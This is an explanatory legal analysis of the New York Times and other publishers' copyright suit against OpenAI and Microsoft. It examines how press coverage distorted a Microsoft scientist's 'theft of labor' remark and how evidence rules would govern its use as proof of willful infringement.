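# Microsoft's "theft of labor" remark and the question of willful infringement in the New York Times copyright suit

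## The lawsuit and what the judge has been asked to decide

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of copyright suits before Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan. Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its partner and investor, of copying their work without permission to build and run AI products. The New York Times filed the best-known of these suits on December 27, 2023. In September 2026, a brief by the Times and other publishers was unsealed. According to press accounts, it contained a remark by a Microsoft research director that the mass taking of people's work for AI was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". The remark's legal significance depends on what the court must decide first.

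### Who is suing whom

The "news plaintiffs" in the litigation are five publishers or groups of publishers. PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing, lists them as The New York Times; the Daily News group, eight papers that include the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones; and The Intercept. They are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, the "asserted works", including 6,030,928 from the Times published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts place only 6.3 million of the articles in its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the rest.

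The Authors Guild, an advocacy group for writers, sued OpenAI over books in September 2023, three months before the Times sued. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Stein in April 2025 as one multidistrict litigation, which lets a single federal judge handle the pretrial work for suits from different places. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence.

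The case has shrunk since then. In April 2025 Stein refused to dismiss claims over copying more than three years old, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). He also kept the claims of contributory infringement, which is liability for intentionally contributing to someone else's infringement. After the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the publishers gave up their theory that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by chatbot users. In August 2026 Stein dismissed that theory for good in the Times and Daily News cases and refused to let those plaintiffs add new contributory theories against Microsoft. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the orders.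 The remaining claims are mostly for direct infringement, meaning copying that OpenAI or Microsoft did itself.

### The copying at issue

The plaintiffs' motion divides the copying into five stages. Four are acquisition, training, grounding and outputs. The public version of September 4 redacts the fifth.

Acquisition means gathering the text. OpenAI built its own collections of web pages for its early GPT models, and from GPT-3 onward it also used Common Crawl, a nonprofit's enormous public archive of the web. It obtained another collection, the New York Times Annotated Corpus, under a license that allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. That corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI responds that it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, bypassed no paywalls and never fine-tuned GPT-3 on the Annotated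 Corpus. The last denial, at least as summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), does not cover other uses OpenAI may have made of the corpus.

Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns from a very large body of text, including copied articles. In its motion papers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI says the purpose is to distill broad patterns of language and facts about the world so that the model can write new text.

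Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, happens later, each time a user asks something the model needs to look up. OpenAI's version is called Browse. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then picks promising pages, requests their text, takes excerpts and writes an answer with links. OpenAI says that in over 96% of the instances the publishers complain of, it received only Bing's snippets and never requested the page. In a proposed amended complaint of June 2026, The New York Times (2026) alleges that the companies use Bing's index to produce excerpts and summaries much longer than an ordinary search engine would show.

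The dispute over outputs concerns answers that repeat an article's wording. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and by OpenAI's account the plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates. When those experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce text, they got partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested for. The publishers object to the sample, and their objection has led to a separate motion.

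### Summary judgment, fair use and the order of the questions

A federal judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute over any fact that could change the outcome and the law entitles the side asking for it to win. Both sides have asked for it. Stein must consider each motion separately, giving the opposing side the benefit of the doubt on contested evidence, and he can deny them all and leave the case to a jury. He can also rule on one kind of copying and send another to trial.

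Most of the argument is over fair use, a defense in US copyright law (17 U.S.C. § 107) under which some unlicensed copying is not infringement. The companies have to prove it. Courts weigh four factors together:

- The purpose and character of the use: copying for a purpose or with a character different from the original's, called transformative use, weighs toward fair use, while commercial copying tends to weigh against it.
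- The nature of the copyrighted work: published, factual writing gets less protection than fiction or unpublished work.
- The amount taken: courts ask how much of the work the defendant copied, and whether its purpose called for that much.
- Market harm: courts ask what the use does to the market for the work, or to the work's value.

Under section 107 of the statute, a fair use is "not an infringement of copyright", so if the companies' copying was fair, there are no infringement damages to calculate, whatever an employee thought of the copying. A court reaches the question of willfulness only if the fair use defense fails. Infringement is willful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. A finding of willfulness raises the maximum statutory damages, an amount per infringed work that an owner may choose instead of proving its losses. So unless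 the Microsoft remark bears on fair use itself, it becomes relevant only if that defense fails.

Late in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a defense that sounds relevant here from its answers to the news complaints. The defense was that OpenAI had reasonably believed its acts were fair use. The law firm McKool Smith noted the change and saw no obvious reason for it. OpenAI kept its separate defense that the acts were fair use.

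### What each motion asks for

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment on Friday, September 4, 2026.

The news plaintiffs want Stein to reject fair use and hold the companies liable for the copying. They also want partial judgment on a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing copyright management information such as an author's name. Finally, they want a ruling that statutory damages be calculated per article. PPC Land's list of their requests does not include a finding of willfulness.

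The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Articles that don't meet both tests would go to a jury even if the plaintiffs won this motion completely.

OpenAI asks for three rulings. The first is that pretraining was fair use. It argues that the purpose was transformative, citing two 2025 decisions by federal judges in California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. It describes the articles as heavily factual, with examples including sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. It says copying them whole was reasonable because the models are designed not to display them. On market harm, it cites the Times's rising revenue and record subscriber numbers, along with an analysis by Avi Goldfarb, an economist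 it retained, who found no effect of ChatGPT use on visits to the publishers' sites.

OpenAI's second request concerns Browse, which it argues is fair use or, failing that, covered by an implied license. The license argument relies on robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell automated crawlers to stay away. OpenAI announced its browsing agent in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the agent. OpenAI infers consent from the delay. If Stein agreed, copies that Browse made before it was blocked would be lawful even if they were not fair use.

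The third request is to throw out the Digital Millennium Copyright Act claim. OpenAI says its scripts were meant to extract readable text from raw web code, and that any loss of author names or notices was a side effect. It also argues that removing such information for a fair use cannot have helped anyone infringe, so part of this claim also depends on the fair use ruling.

Microsoft seeks judgment on every claim against it in the Times and Daily News complaints. Law360's headline, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*, summarizes its main argument. The book authors filed their own motion the same day. The Authors Guild says the motion asks Stein to find that both companies infringed by pirating books and training on them.

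The sides answered each other on October 23. On the first factor, the publishers argue that training and grounding share the original articles' purpose of delivering news to readers. They also say the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalize. If the record supports this, it weakens the case that the copying was justified. On the implied license, the publishers say that copyright is not an opt-out system and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking and by suing. These arguments appear in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Neither of the California rulings binds a court in New York. The Times wants the case judged under Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent, and says the California plaintiffs never showed that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios'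 *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

### The sanctions motion

For now, the publishers are pressing their grounding and output claims only against Microsoft. On July 9, 2026, they filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, and they say those claims against OpenAI are not ripe until the court rules on it.

The News Plaintiffs (2026) make two accusations. One is that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to do this, and the publishers' lawyers and experts ended up searching the data themselves in a tightly controlled room in San Francisco. In April 2026 OpenAI's corporate witness, Vincent Monaco, sat for a second deposition on the court's order. The publishers say he conceded that OpenAI could run such searches and had been running them since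 before the first of them sued. Redactions cover most of the testimony, so an outsider can't check how plainly he said it.

The publishers' other accusation is that OpenAI failed for more than a year to preserve records of what ChatGPT told users. They say it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into unsearchable form, and that deletions continued even after the court ordered it to keep the logs. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News papers, accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI has presented the dispute over logs as a matter of its users' privacy. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, its page about the case, it objects that the Times wanted it to keep even chats that users had chosen to delete.

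The publishers have asked the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20-million-conversation sample; to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic grounding on and regurgitation of" their articles; to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise; to instruct the jury on that finding; and to award the publishers their fees. The finding would settle the facts that the grounding and output claims against OpenAI depend on. Barring the sample would prevent OpenAI from citing its figure of 24 reproductions in 20 million chats, but it could still cite its expert's prompting tests, one of which produced no verbatim text in more than 68,000 answers about 710 of the articles.

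Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang put off an earlier sanctions request and ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text.

### Where the case stands

The Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI on fair use in the first days of September 2026, shortly before the three motions were filed. The Microsoft remark became public through an unsealing on September 17. On September 28, the news plaintiffs asked Stein to give the Justice Department's statement no weight, arguing that it ignored both the evidence and the Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

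On November 6 Stein allowed 56 friend-of-the-court briefs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, had asked to file in support of neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation thinks training was likely fair use, but that grounding, which means fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, likely is not. The case could split this way, and the companies could then still be found liable for grounding even if they won on pretraining.

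November 6 was also the deadline for reply briefs, under the schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Both companies have requested oral argument. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a hearing date or of a ruling on either summary judgment or the July sanctions motion. Any trial would come in 2027 at the earliest.

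## What the unsealed documents say, and who wrote them

The publishers' lawyers filed their summary judgment brief with its most damaging passages redacted. The court unsealed most of those passages on Thursday, September 17, 2026. Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, spotted the new version and posted it on X. The Financial Times, the Washington Post, 404 Media and The New York Times all wrote about it the same day, according to Constantin's (2026) report for The Next Web, *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*.

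The 92-page brief combines short quotations from memos, messages, company data and sworn testimony. Most readers know these quotations only from press accounts, which are also the source of the wording here. Those accounts sometimes disagree about who wrote what, and several overstate what was written.

### Brent Hecht's three remarks

The brief opens with two quotations from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science, each from a different document. Constantin describes Hecht as a research scientist and points out that he is neither a board member nor the chief executive. The Corvallis Advocate's *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026), a reprint of an article by Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab, has a fuller version of the first quotation. Scire doesn't date Hecht's words or name a recipient, so it is unclear whether he wrote them before or after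 the Times sued in December 2023. The purpose of the documents is also unclear.

The first remark is a prediction about how other people will judge large models. "Millions of people around the world will soon consider", Hecht wrote, the models' "hoovering up" of all their work to be "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". He may have agreed with them, or he may only have wanted the company to be ready for their reaction. His next sentence suggests some sympathy. He wrote that almost nobody had meant their content for this use and that nobody was paying them for it. He makes these factual claims in his own voice, and they explain why people might feel robbed, but he doesn't call the practice theft in either.

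The second remark comes closer to stating Hecht's own moral view. In the other document, according to Constantin, Hecht called the practice perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Constantin puts "perhaps" outside the quotation marks. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* has "potentially" instead, and TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft* (2026) reports that Hecht said generative AI could be the largest labor theft ever. All three accounts include a qualifier, but its exact wording is uncertain. Without the rest of the sentence, a reader can't rule out that Hecht was again describing how others would see the practice. Even if he was giving his own moral judgment, "theft of labor" is not a copyright concept. US copyright law protects original expression, regardless of how much work went into it.

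The third remark is about the law, and the publishers' lawyers wrote most of the sentence that contains it. *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor"* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article, reproduces the passage. In it, the publishers write that a fair use win for Microsoft and OpenAI "would" arguably "make a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", and they credit the thought to Hecht, whom they call an executive. They quote only those words as Hecht's, and the subject of the sentence, a fair use win for the two companies, is their own wording.

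That leaves out what Hecht thought would make a mockery of fair use, and journalists have interpreted it differently. According to TechSpot, he argued that the companies might have to make a mockery of fair use to win the lawsuit. *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use* (Harper, 2026) attributes the mockery to web scraping. If Hecht wrote the document before the Times sued, TechSpot's reading can't be right. The word "arguably" is outside the quotation marks, but it probably reflects a hedge in the original, because the publishers' lawyers had no reason to weaken their own sentence.

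If the remark is read as a legal opinion, it comes from a scientist, is probably hedged, and concerns something the reported excerpt does not identify. As far as the excerpts show, Hecht was referring to the work of everyone who has put something online. He does not mention OpenAI, the Times or news articles in any of the three phrases.

### How headlines turned a prediction into an admission

Many headlines made Hecht sound more senior than he was. Harper's headline and TechSpot's call him an "exec", as does Hale (2026), *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was 'the largest theft of labor'*. Dent (2026), *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*, calls him an "executive". The publishers' lawyers had already used "executive" in the passage that Wilkins quotes. The word suggests authority over what the company copied, but nothing in the reported excerpts shows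 that Hecht had any. Wilkins's headline accurately calls him a "director", though that word can mislead because it can also mean a member of a company's board.

Hale's and Dent's headlines also dropped the qualifier "might be", which TechSpot kept. In Hale's, the executive says that AI scraping "was" the largest theft of labor, and in Dent's he calls it that.

Wilkins went furthest in presenting the prediction as an admission. His article begins with a joke about the threat of perjury, as if Hecht had been testifying, but according to Constantin, Hecht wrote both remarks in documents. Wilkins then says top AI executives admitted that it took "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" to train the models, though the original remark was one employee's forecast of public opinion. The Freelance's *The 'largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026), from a branch of Britain's National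 Union of Journalists, calls the other phrase a "confession" and presents it, with no qualifier, as Hecht's view.

Other accounts attribute the remark to more than one person. The News International's *OpenAI and Microsoft quotes on AI threaten news copyright defense* (2026) attributes the labor phrase to "tech executives". AJC's *Microsoft and OpenAI workers worried they were helping 'largest theft of labor'* (2026) attributes the worry to staff at both companies. Harper reports that Microsoft employees "internally debated" whether OpenAI was committing the theft, but quotes nobody answering Hecht.

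Harper and Dent also both present the remark as an accusation against OpenAI. That changes its meaning considerably, because a Microsoft employee would then be criticizing a business partner rather than his own employer. In TechSpot's broader version, Hecht was describing how Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies train their models on material from the open internet.

A few accounts were more careful. TechSpot's article, unlike its headline, begins by saying that Hecht "predicted" how people would see large language models. Deccan Chronicle's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, attributes the accusation to the Times in its headline. But "knew" is still a strong claim, because Hecht could foresee that people would be angry without knowing, or believing, that the law was on their side.

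### Nick Turley on users who won't click

The unsealed statements with the clearest dates are memos by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI. Harper dates one to February 2023 and another to June 2023. In February, Turley wrote that "users won't click" links to sources, however prominently OpenAI showed them, and that its AI products were "largely substitutive, period". He meant that people would use the products in place of the publishers' own pages. In June, he wrote that publishers faced "an existential threat" and that the products would become "more and more substitutive" as they improved.

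Most readers will have seen these phrases in a single sentence. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), an article in the trade publication Digiday, combines them in its summary: publishers face an "existential threat" from products that are already "largely substitutive, period" and will become more so as they improve. If Harper's dates are right, the first and last parts of that sentence come from June and the middle from February, so the summary makes two memos look like one. But the dates also show that Turley still held the same view four months later.

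Both memos were written before the Times sued. The February one also came a month before OpenAI announced a web-browsing plugin for ChatGPT. A complaint that users ignore links makes most sense for a product that fetches web pages and cites them, so Turley may have been thinking more about grounding than pretraining. How far his words help the publishers prove market harm is a separate question.

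Wilkins attributes the phrases "existential threat" and "substitutive" to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Harper, Scire, and Davies and Guaglione all attribute them to Turley, and Harper dates Turley's memos, so Wilkins probably mixed up the two men.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said something similar under oath. Davies and Guaglione quote him as saying that talking to chatbots "has substituted", by giving people the information on the AI platform "versus needing to go to the underlying source". Their quotation has an ellipsis right after "substituted", so the verb's object may be missing. Nadella's statement best fits the headlines about an executive under threat of perjury, but it got much less attention than Hecht's.

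### The "doom loop" document and the Copilot figures

The brief also quotes a Microsoft document about the company's dealings with its text suppliers. Its author wrote that "Our AI content strategy has started a 'doom loop'" that would damage both Microsoft's models and "the entire web at the same time". In this loop, a chatbot answers questions with information from publishers' pages, so fewer readers visit those pages, and the publishers earn less and produce less. The chatbot then has less new material to draw on, and its answers get worse. The author found it "highly unusual" for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers" and wrote that Microsoft had created this situation for itself.

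Nobody seems to know who wrote the passage. Scire and Constantin both attribute it only to a Microsoft document. Davies and Guaglione attribute it to "a Microsoft executive", as does AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026), which adds that the executive is unnamed. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, attributes it to a Microsoft director, which readers of that week's news would naturally take to mean Hecht.

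It is also unclear who wrote a related line, that large language models "are a product that destroys its supply chain". Scire found it in "a separate policy document", Harper reports that it comes from memos by Hecht, and AV Club attributes it to an unnamed executive. Harper may well be right, since the idea is close to Hecht's other remarks, but the other two accounts don't support the attribution. Scire also quotes, without naming an author, a warning in internal Microsoft communications of a "real risk" that generative AI could "significantly disrupt the employment of the very people" whose work had gone into training it.

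It matters who wrote the "doom loop" passage because it sounds like an assessment of Microsoft's business from the inside, perhaps meant for people who could change it. The passage refers to "our" strategy and a situation "we have created", while Hecht's best-known remarks are about what the public will think, or about the whole practice of training on other people's work. The excerpt could come from a strategy paper for senior management or a discussion draft by a junior analyst, and the strategy paper would be stronger evidence of Microsoft's thinking.

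The brief backs up the "doom loop" with Microsoft's own data on click-through rates, which measure how often people who see a link click on it. Davies and Guaglione report that the rates for the Times's and Daily News's sites were 83% to 93% lower in Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, than in ordinary Bing search. For example, if a link shown 1,000 times in Bing brought 100 visits, a link shown 1,000 times in Copilot would bring between 7 and 17.

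AV Club describes the same range as a fall over time, with clicks from Bing dropping by 83% to 93% after AI summaries came into wide use. That would be a far worse loss for the publishers. A comparison between two products doesn't show how many visits a newspaper lost overall, because that also depends on how many people switched from Bing to Copilot and what they used it for. Davies and Guaglione's description is more specific about what Microsoft compared and is probably correct. Constantin gives a maximum of 94% for news sites, and the extra percentage point could come from another publisher's sites or from rounding.

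### Greg Brockman, predicted sentences and a paywall "hack"

Brockman's messages are informal, and the coverage gives no dates for them. Scire quotes him telling colleagues that OpenAI was "excellent at news btw" and that whenever he tried generating text from the Times, the model seemed to "predict the next sentence pretty well". In another, he wrote that it seemed "particularly good at predicting text of news articles" and that when he cut off a Times article mid-sentence, it finished the sentence "on point". Davies and Guaglione add that he called the models "very good at any news task".

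Language models work by predicting what text comes next, so Brockman was partly saying that the technology worked. A model can finish a newspaper sentence well either because it has memorized the article or because it has learned how newspaper sentences usually go, and his messages don't show which was the case. TechSpot says in its subheading that he admitted ChatGPT can complete sentences from Times articles "verbatim". That word doesn't appear in the messages Scire quotes, and she says they were about OpenAI's model, without mentioning ChatGPT.

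According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), an OpenAI researcher told Brockman about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". Scire quotes Brockman's answer, "ah nice", and reports that the filing shows OpenAI employees going out of their way to evade news paywalls to scrape websites.

The two quoted messages alone show only that someone at OpenAI knew a way around the Times's paywall and that the company's president was pleased to hear about it. They don't reveal whether anyone used the method to collect training data, how many articles it reached, or when. OpenAI denied in its October court papers that it had bypassed any paywalls. That denial could be consistent with the messages if the researcher found the method but never used it at scale, though the publishers clearly want Judge Stein to infer otherwise. Whether getting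 past a paywall weighs against fair use at all is a separate legal dispute.

According to PayAuthors, Nadella testified that companies should license content behind a paywall. He may have been speaking for himself or for Microsoft, and the summary does not show what question he was answering. His statement doesn't contradict Microsoft's fair use argument outright, since an executive can think that companies should license paywalled material and still believe that the law allows copying from open pages.

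### How Microsoft and OpenAI have responded

In an emailed statement that Scire quotes, a Microsoft spokesperson said that Hecht's comments "reflect one employee's individual perspective, are not a legal analysis" and don't represent the company's views. The spokesperson did not dispute the wording or say that the publishers had taken it out of context.

The reply fits Hecht's remark about fair use, which is a scientist's opinion on a legal question. It is harder to apply to the "doom loop" passage, which uses "our" and "we" for the company's strategy, and it can't apply to the click-through rates, which are Microsoft's own measurements. A chief executive's sworn testimony is also hard to dismiss as one employee's perspective. The reply, as Scire quotes it, doesn't address any of these.

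Microsoft's public position on training data has been quite different from Hecht's. In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, told CNBC that content on the open web had been fair use since the 1990s under a kind of social contract, and called it "freeware", TechSpot reported. Microsoft also relied on fair use in its summary judgment motion, according to Law360. Hecht's documents show that someone inside the company saw the social contract in nearly the opposite way, but they don't show whether Suleyman or Microsoft's lawyers ever read them.

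Scire's article contains no comment from OpenAI or from Hecht. OpenAI has answered the publishers' motion in court, and its denial about paywalls there is the closest it has come to responding to Brockman's exchange. Hecht does not appear to have explained publicly what he meant. He could clear up several uncertainties, including when he wrote the documents and what he thought would make a mockery of fair use.

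### Excerpts chosen by one side

The publishers' lawyers selected all of these quotations to win a motion, and they had no duty to include surrounding text that helped them less. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit quote this way. PayAuthors notes that the brief contains the plaintiffs' characterizations and that the court has not ruled on them. Nobody has shown that the excerpts are inaccurate, but an accurate phrase of six or seven words can still give the wrong idea of the page it came from.

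Hecht's documents are the clearest case, because the published excerpts are consistent with several possibilities. If he was proposing that Microsoft pay the people whose work it used, the prediction of public outrage would be his argument for the proposal, and the document might go on to describe steps the company later took. If he was listing criticisms that Microsoft should expect, the "theft of labor" phrase might be a summary of what critics would say. The full text could also be worse for Microsoft than the excerpts. It might show that he sent his warnings to the people in charge of training data, or that someone replied and told him to stop putting such things in writing.

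The same goes for the "doom loop" document. A writer who tells a company that its strategy is failing usually has another one to recommend. Turley's memos presumably had a purpose too. A product manager might describe a threat to publishers to argue for paying them, or to argue that OpenAI should hurry. Davies and Guaglione report that executives also wrote of the "gazillions" of dollars at stake in selling AI models. That makes the second purpose easy to believe, but it doesn't show what Turley was recommending.

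The publishers have made more of the brief public since September, filing a second updated version on October 16. PayAuthors' summary of that version describes two code-named projects. The publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing index from 2019 to 2022 under the name Project Taxi. They say Microsoft then built and ran a web crawler for OpenAI as Project Mango and told its staff to keep the crawler secret. The October version still redacts what OpenAI paid for the index and the crawler, how many pages the crawler collected, and all of pages 6, 18 and 86.

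## Whether the statements can be used as evidence, and against which company

The court's unsealing of the publishers' brief let the public read Hecht's words, but it did not make them evidence. A judge deciding whether to unseal court papers weighs the public's right to read them against a party's interest in keeping business information private. In early September, PPC Land found traffic figures and revenue comparisons blacked out in the public filings. Companies hide such figures from competitors, but the figures may still be good evidence. Judge Stein could already read the full brief under seal, so the unsealing gave him no new information.

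The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly determine whether Hecht's words can be used as evidence. A document may be admissible for one purpose but not another, or against Microsoft but not OpenAI.

### Hearsay and the scope of Hecht's job

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts normally exclude it, largely because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. Part (D) extends the exemption to statements an employee made while working for the company and "on a matter within the scope of that relationship".

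Under part (D), the employee doesn't need authority to speak for the company. An injured pedestrian can use what a truck driver said about the crash against the trucking firm. The rule wouldn't cover the driver's opinion of the firm's tax returns, because taxes aren't part of the driver's job. Microsoft has said publicly that the Hecht documents reflect one employee's perspective and not the company's views. That would matter under part (C), which covers people whom a company has authorized to speak on a subject, but not under part (D).

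The publishers have to connect Hecht's job to what he wrote about. His title, Director of Applied Science, doesn't settle this, and the press accounts don't describe his duties. The case that his job covered training data and its suppliers looks fairly good. If the "supply chain" line is his, as Harper reports, he wrote about Microsoft's sources of text more than once, probably because it was part of his work. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that connects the "mockery" remark to a plan to scrape news widely. If Microsoft had such a plan and asked Hecht to comment on it, his comments would be within the scope of his job.

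Statements about copyright law are harder to fit within a scientist's job. Microsoft could accept that Hecht worked on training data but argue that assessing fair use was not part of his role. The publishers could reply that a scientist who advises on data has to consider whether the company is allowed to use it. Their argument would be much stronger if his managers had asked him about legal or reputational risk.

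Hecht is also a professor at Northwestern University, according to *Microsoftchef internt* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. If one of the documents was a draft for an academic audience, Microsoft could say that he wrote it as a professor. The publishers would then need a job description, an email assigning him the task or testimony from a colleague to show that he wrote it for Microsoft. Stein must consider the document itself, but under Rule 801 it can't prove the scope of Hecht's job on its own.

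To use the "doom loop" document against Microsoft, the publishers must show that a Microsoft employee wrote it as part of the job. Reporters disagree about who wrote it, but the publishers' lawyers probably know more from the file and from where Microsoft kept it. The document's reference to "our AI content strategy" also helps them. Turley's memos are the easiest to use against his employer, OpenAI, because he was the head of ChatGPT and was describing what its users do with links.

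The hearsay rule would not apply if the publishers offered Hecht's prediction only to show that someone inside Microsoft had raised the issue, because that use does not depend on whether the prediction was correct. To prove willfulness, they would still have to show that his awareness counts as Microsoft's.

### What a scientist may say about the law

Rule 701 allows a witness who is not testifying as an expert to give an opinion only if it is based on what the witness perceived, helps the jury, and doesn't depend on specialized knowledge. Under Rule 704, an opinion isn't objectionable merely because it addresses the issue the court has to decide. Hecht's use of the words "fair use" therefore doesn't automatically disqualify his remark.

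Under Rule 704, judges can still exclude opinions that simply tell a jury what result to reach. The committee that drafted the rule gave the example of a disputed will. A lawyer shouldn't ask a witness whether the dead man had the "capacity to make a will", because the answer depends on a legal standard the witness may not know. The lawyer can ask whether the man understood what he owned and who his relatives were. Similarly, Hecht could testify that Microsoft wasn't paying the people whose work it used, if he knew that from his job, but he probably couldn't testify that the copying was unfair under copyright law.

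Those limits are looser for a document that the publishers offer as Microsoft's own statement. According to the drafters' notes to Rule 801, such statements are generally exempt from the restrictions on opinion and the requirement that a speaker know the facts firsthand. Microsoft therefore can't exclude Hecht's documents just because he is not a lawyer or was guessing about public opinion.

The defense can argue that Hecht's legal opinion wouldn't help the court. Judge Stein doesn't need a scientist to explain fair use, and a jury would get the law from his instructions. The word "theft" is also a problem because it is both an everyday moral term and the name of a crime, and copyright infringement differs from theft in both senses. The factual sentences around these phrases, such as Hecht's statement that almost nobody had meant their content for this use, are probably better evidence.

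All of this evidence must also be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Both sides can cite an earlier ruling in this litigation. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for material on how the Times used AI tools and what it said about them. Magistrate Judge Wang refused because fair use requires scrutiny of the defendant's use of the work. The publishers can argue that Microsoft's documents concern Microsoft's own use. Microsoft can respond that the documents show an employee's opinion of that use, not the use itself. Wang was deciding what the Times had to hand over, so her ruling doesn't determine what a jury may hear.

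### Unfair prejudice and use for one purpose

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favors the side offering the evidence. The drafters used "unfair prejudice" to mean a tendency to push a jury toward a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one, so evidence isn't unfair just because it damages a party's case.

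The court may well exclude the phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" because it could lead jurors to punish Microsoft for what the industry did to everyone who ever put something online, while the case concerns particular news articles. The phrase's value as proof depends on details missing from the press accounts, most importantly the date. If Hecht wrote it in 2024, it would be weak evidence of what anyone knew when OpenAI trained its early models, though it could still matter for later copying. The publishers would argue that such strong language from a director shows that he had noticed a serious problem.

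The "doom loop" passage should be easier to admit. It is also dramatic, but it describes a business mechanism, and a jury can check part of it against the click-through figures.

Stein could admit only part of a document, for example by letting the publishers show Hecht's factual sentences with the line about theft blacked out. He could also admit the document for a limited purpose. Under Rule 105, if evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, the judge must tell the jury so when a party asks. Stein could, for example, tell jurors to consider Hecht's warnings when deciding whether Microsoft infringed willfully, but to ignore them when deciding whether the copying was fair.

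Lawyers have long doubted that jurors can do this. A more reliable method is to divide the trial, which Rule 42(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows. The jury would decide on infringement first and hear the "theft of labor" remark only if it found infringement. The publishers would probably object, since the remark would then come too late to affect that verdict.

Microsoft has another protection if the excerpts are misleading. Normally it couldn't offer Hecht's statements itself, because the exemption for a party's statements applies only when an opponent offers them. But Rule 106 lets Microsoft require the publishers to include any other part of a document that the jury ought in fairness to see alongside the excerpt. Since a 2023 amendment, this applies even over a hearsay objection. If Hecht went on to explain that he was only listing what critics would say, the jury could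 read that too.

### Using a Microsoft document against OpenAI

A court can't group the companies together the way Moren does in concluding from the excerpts that "all the people at these companies knew exactly what they were doing". Hecht worked for Microsoft, so the hearsay exemption for employees' statements applies against Microsoft. His words are ordinary hearsay if the publishers offer them against OpenAI to prove that what he said is true. In a joint trial, OpenAI could ask Stein to tell the jury to consider them only against Microsoft.

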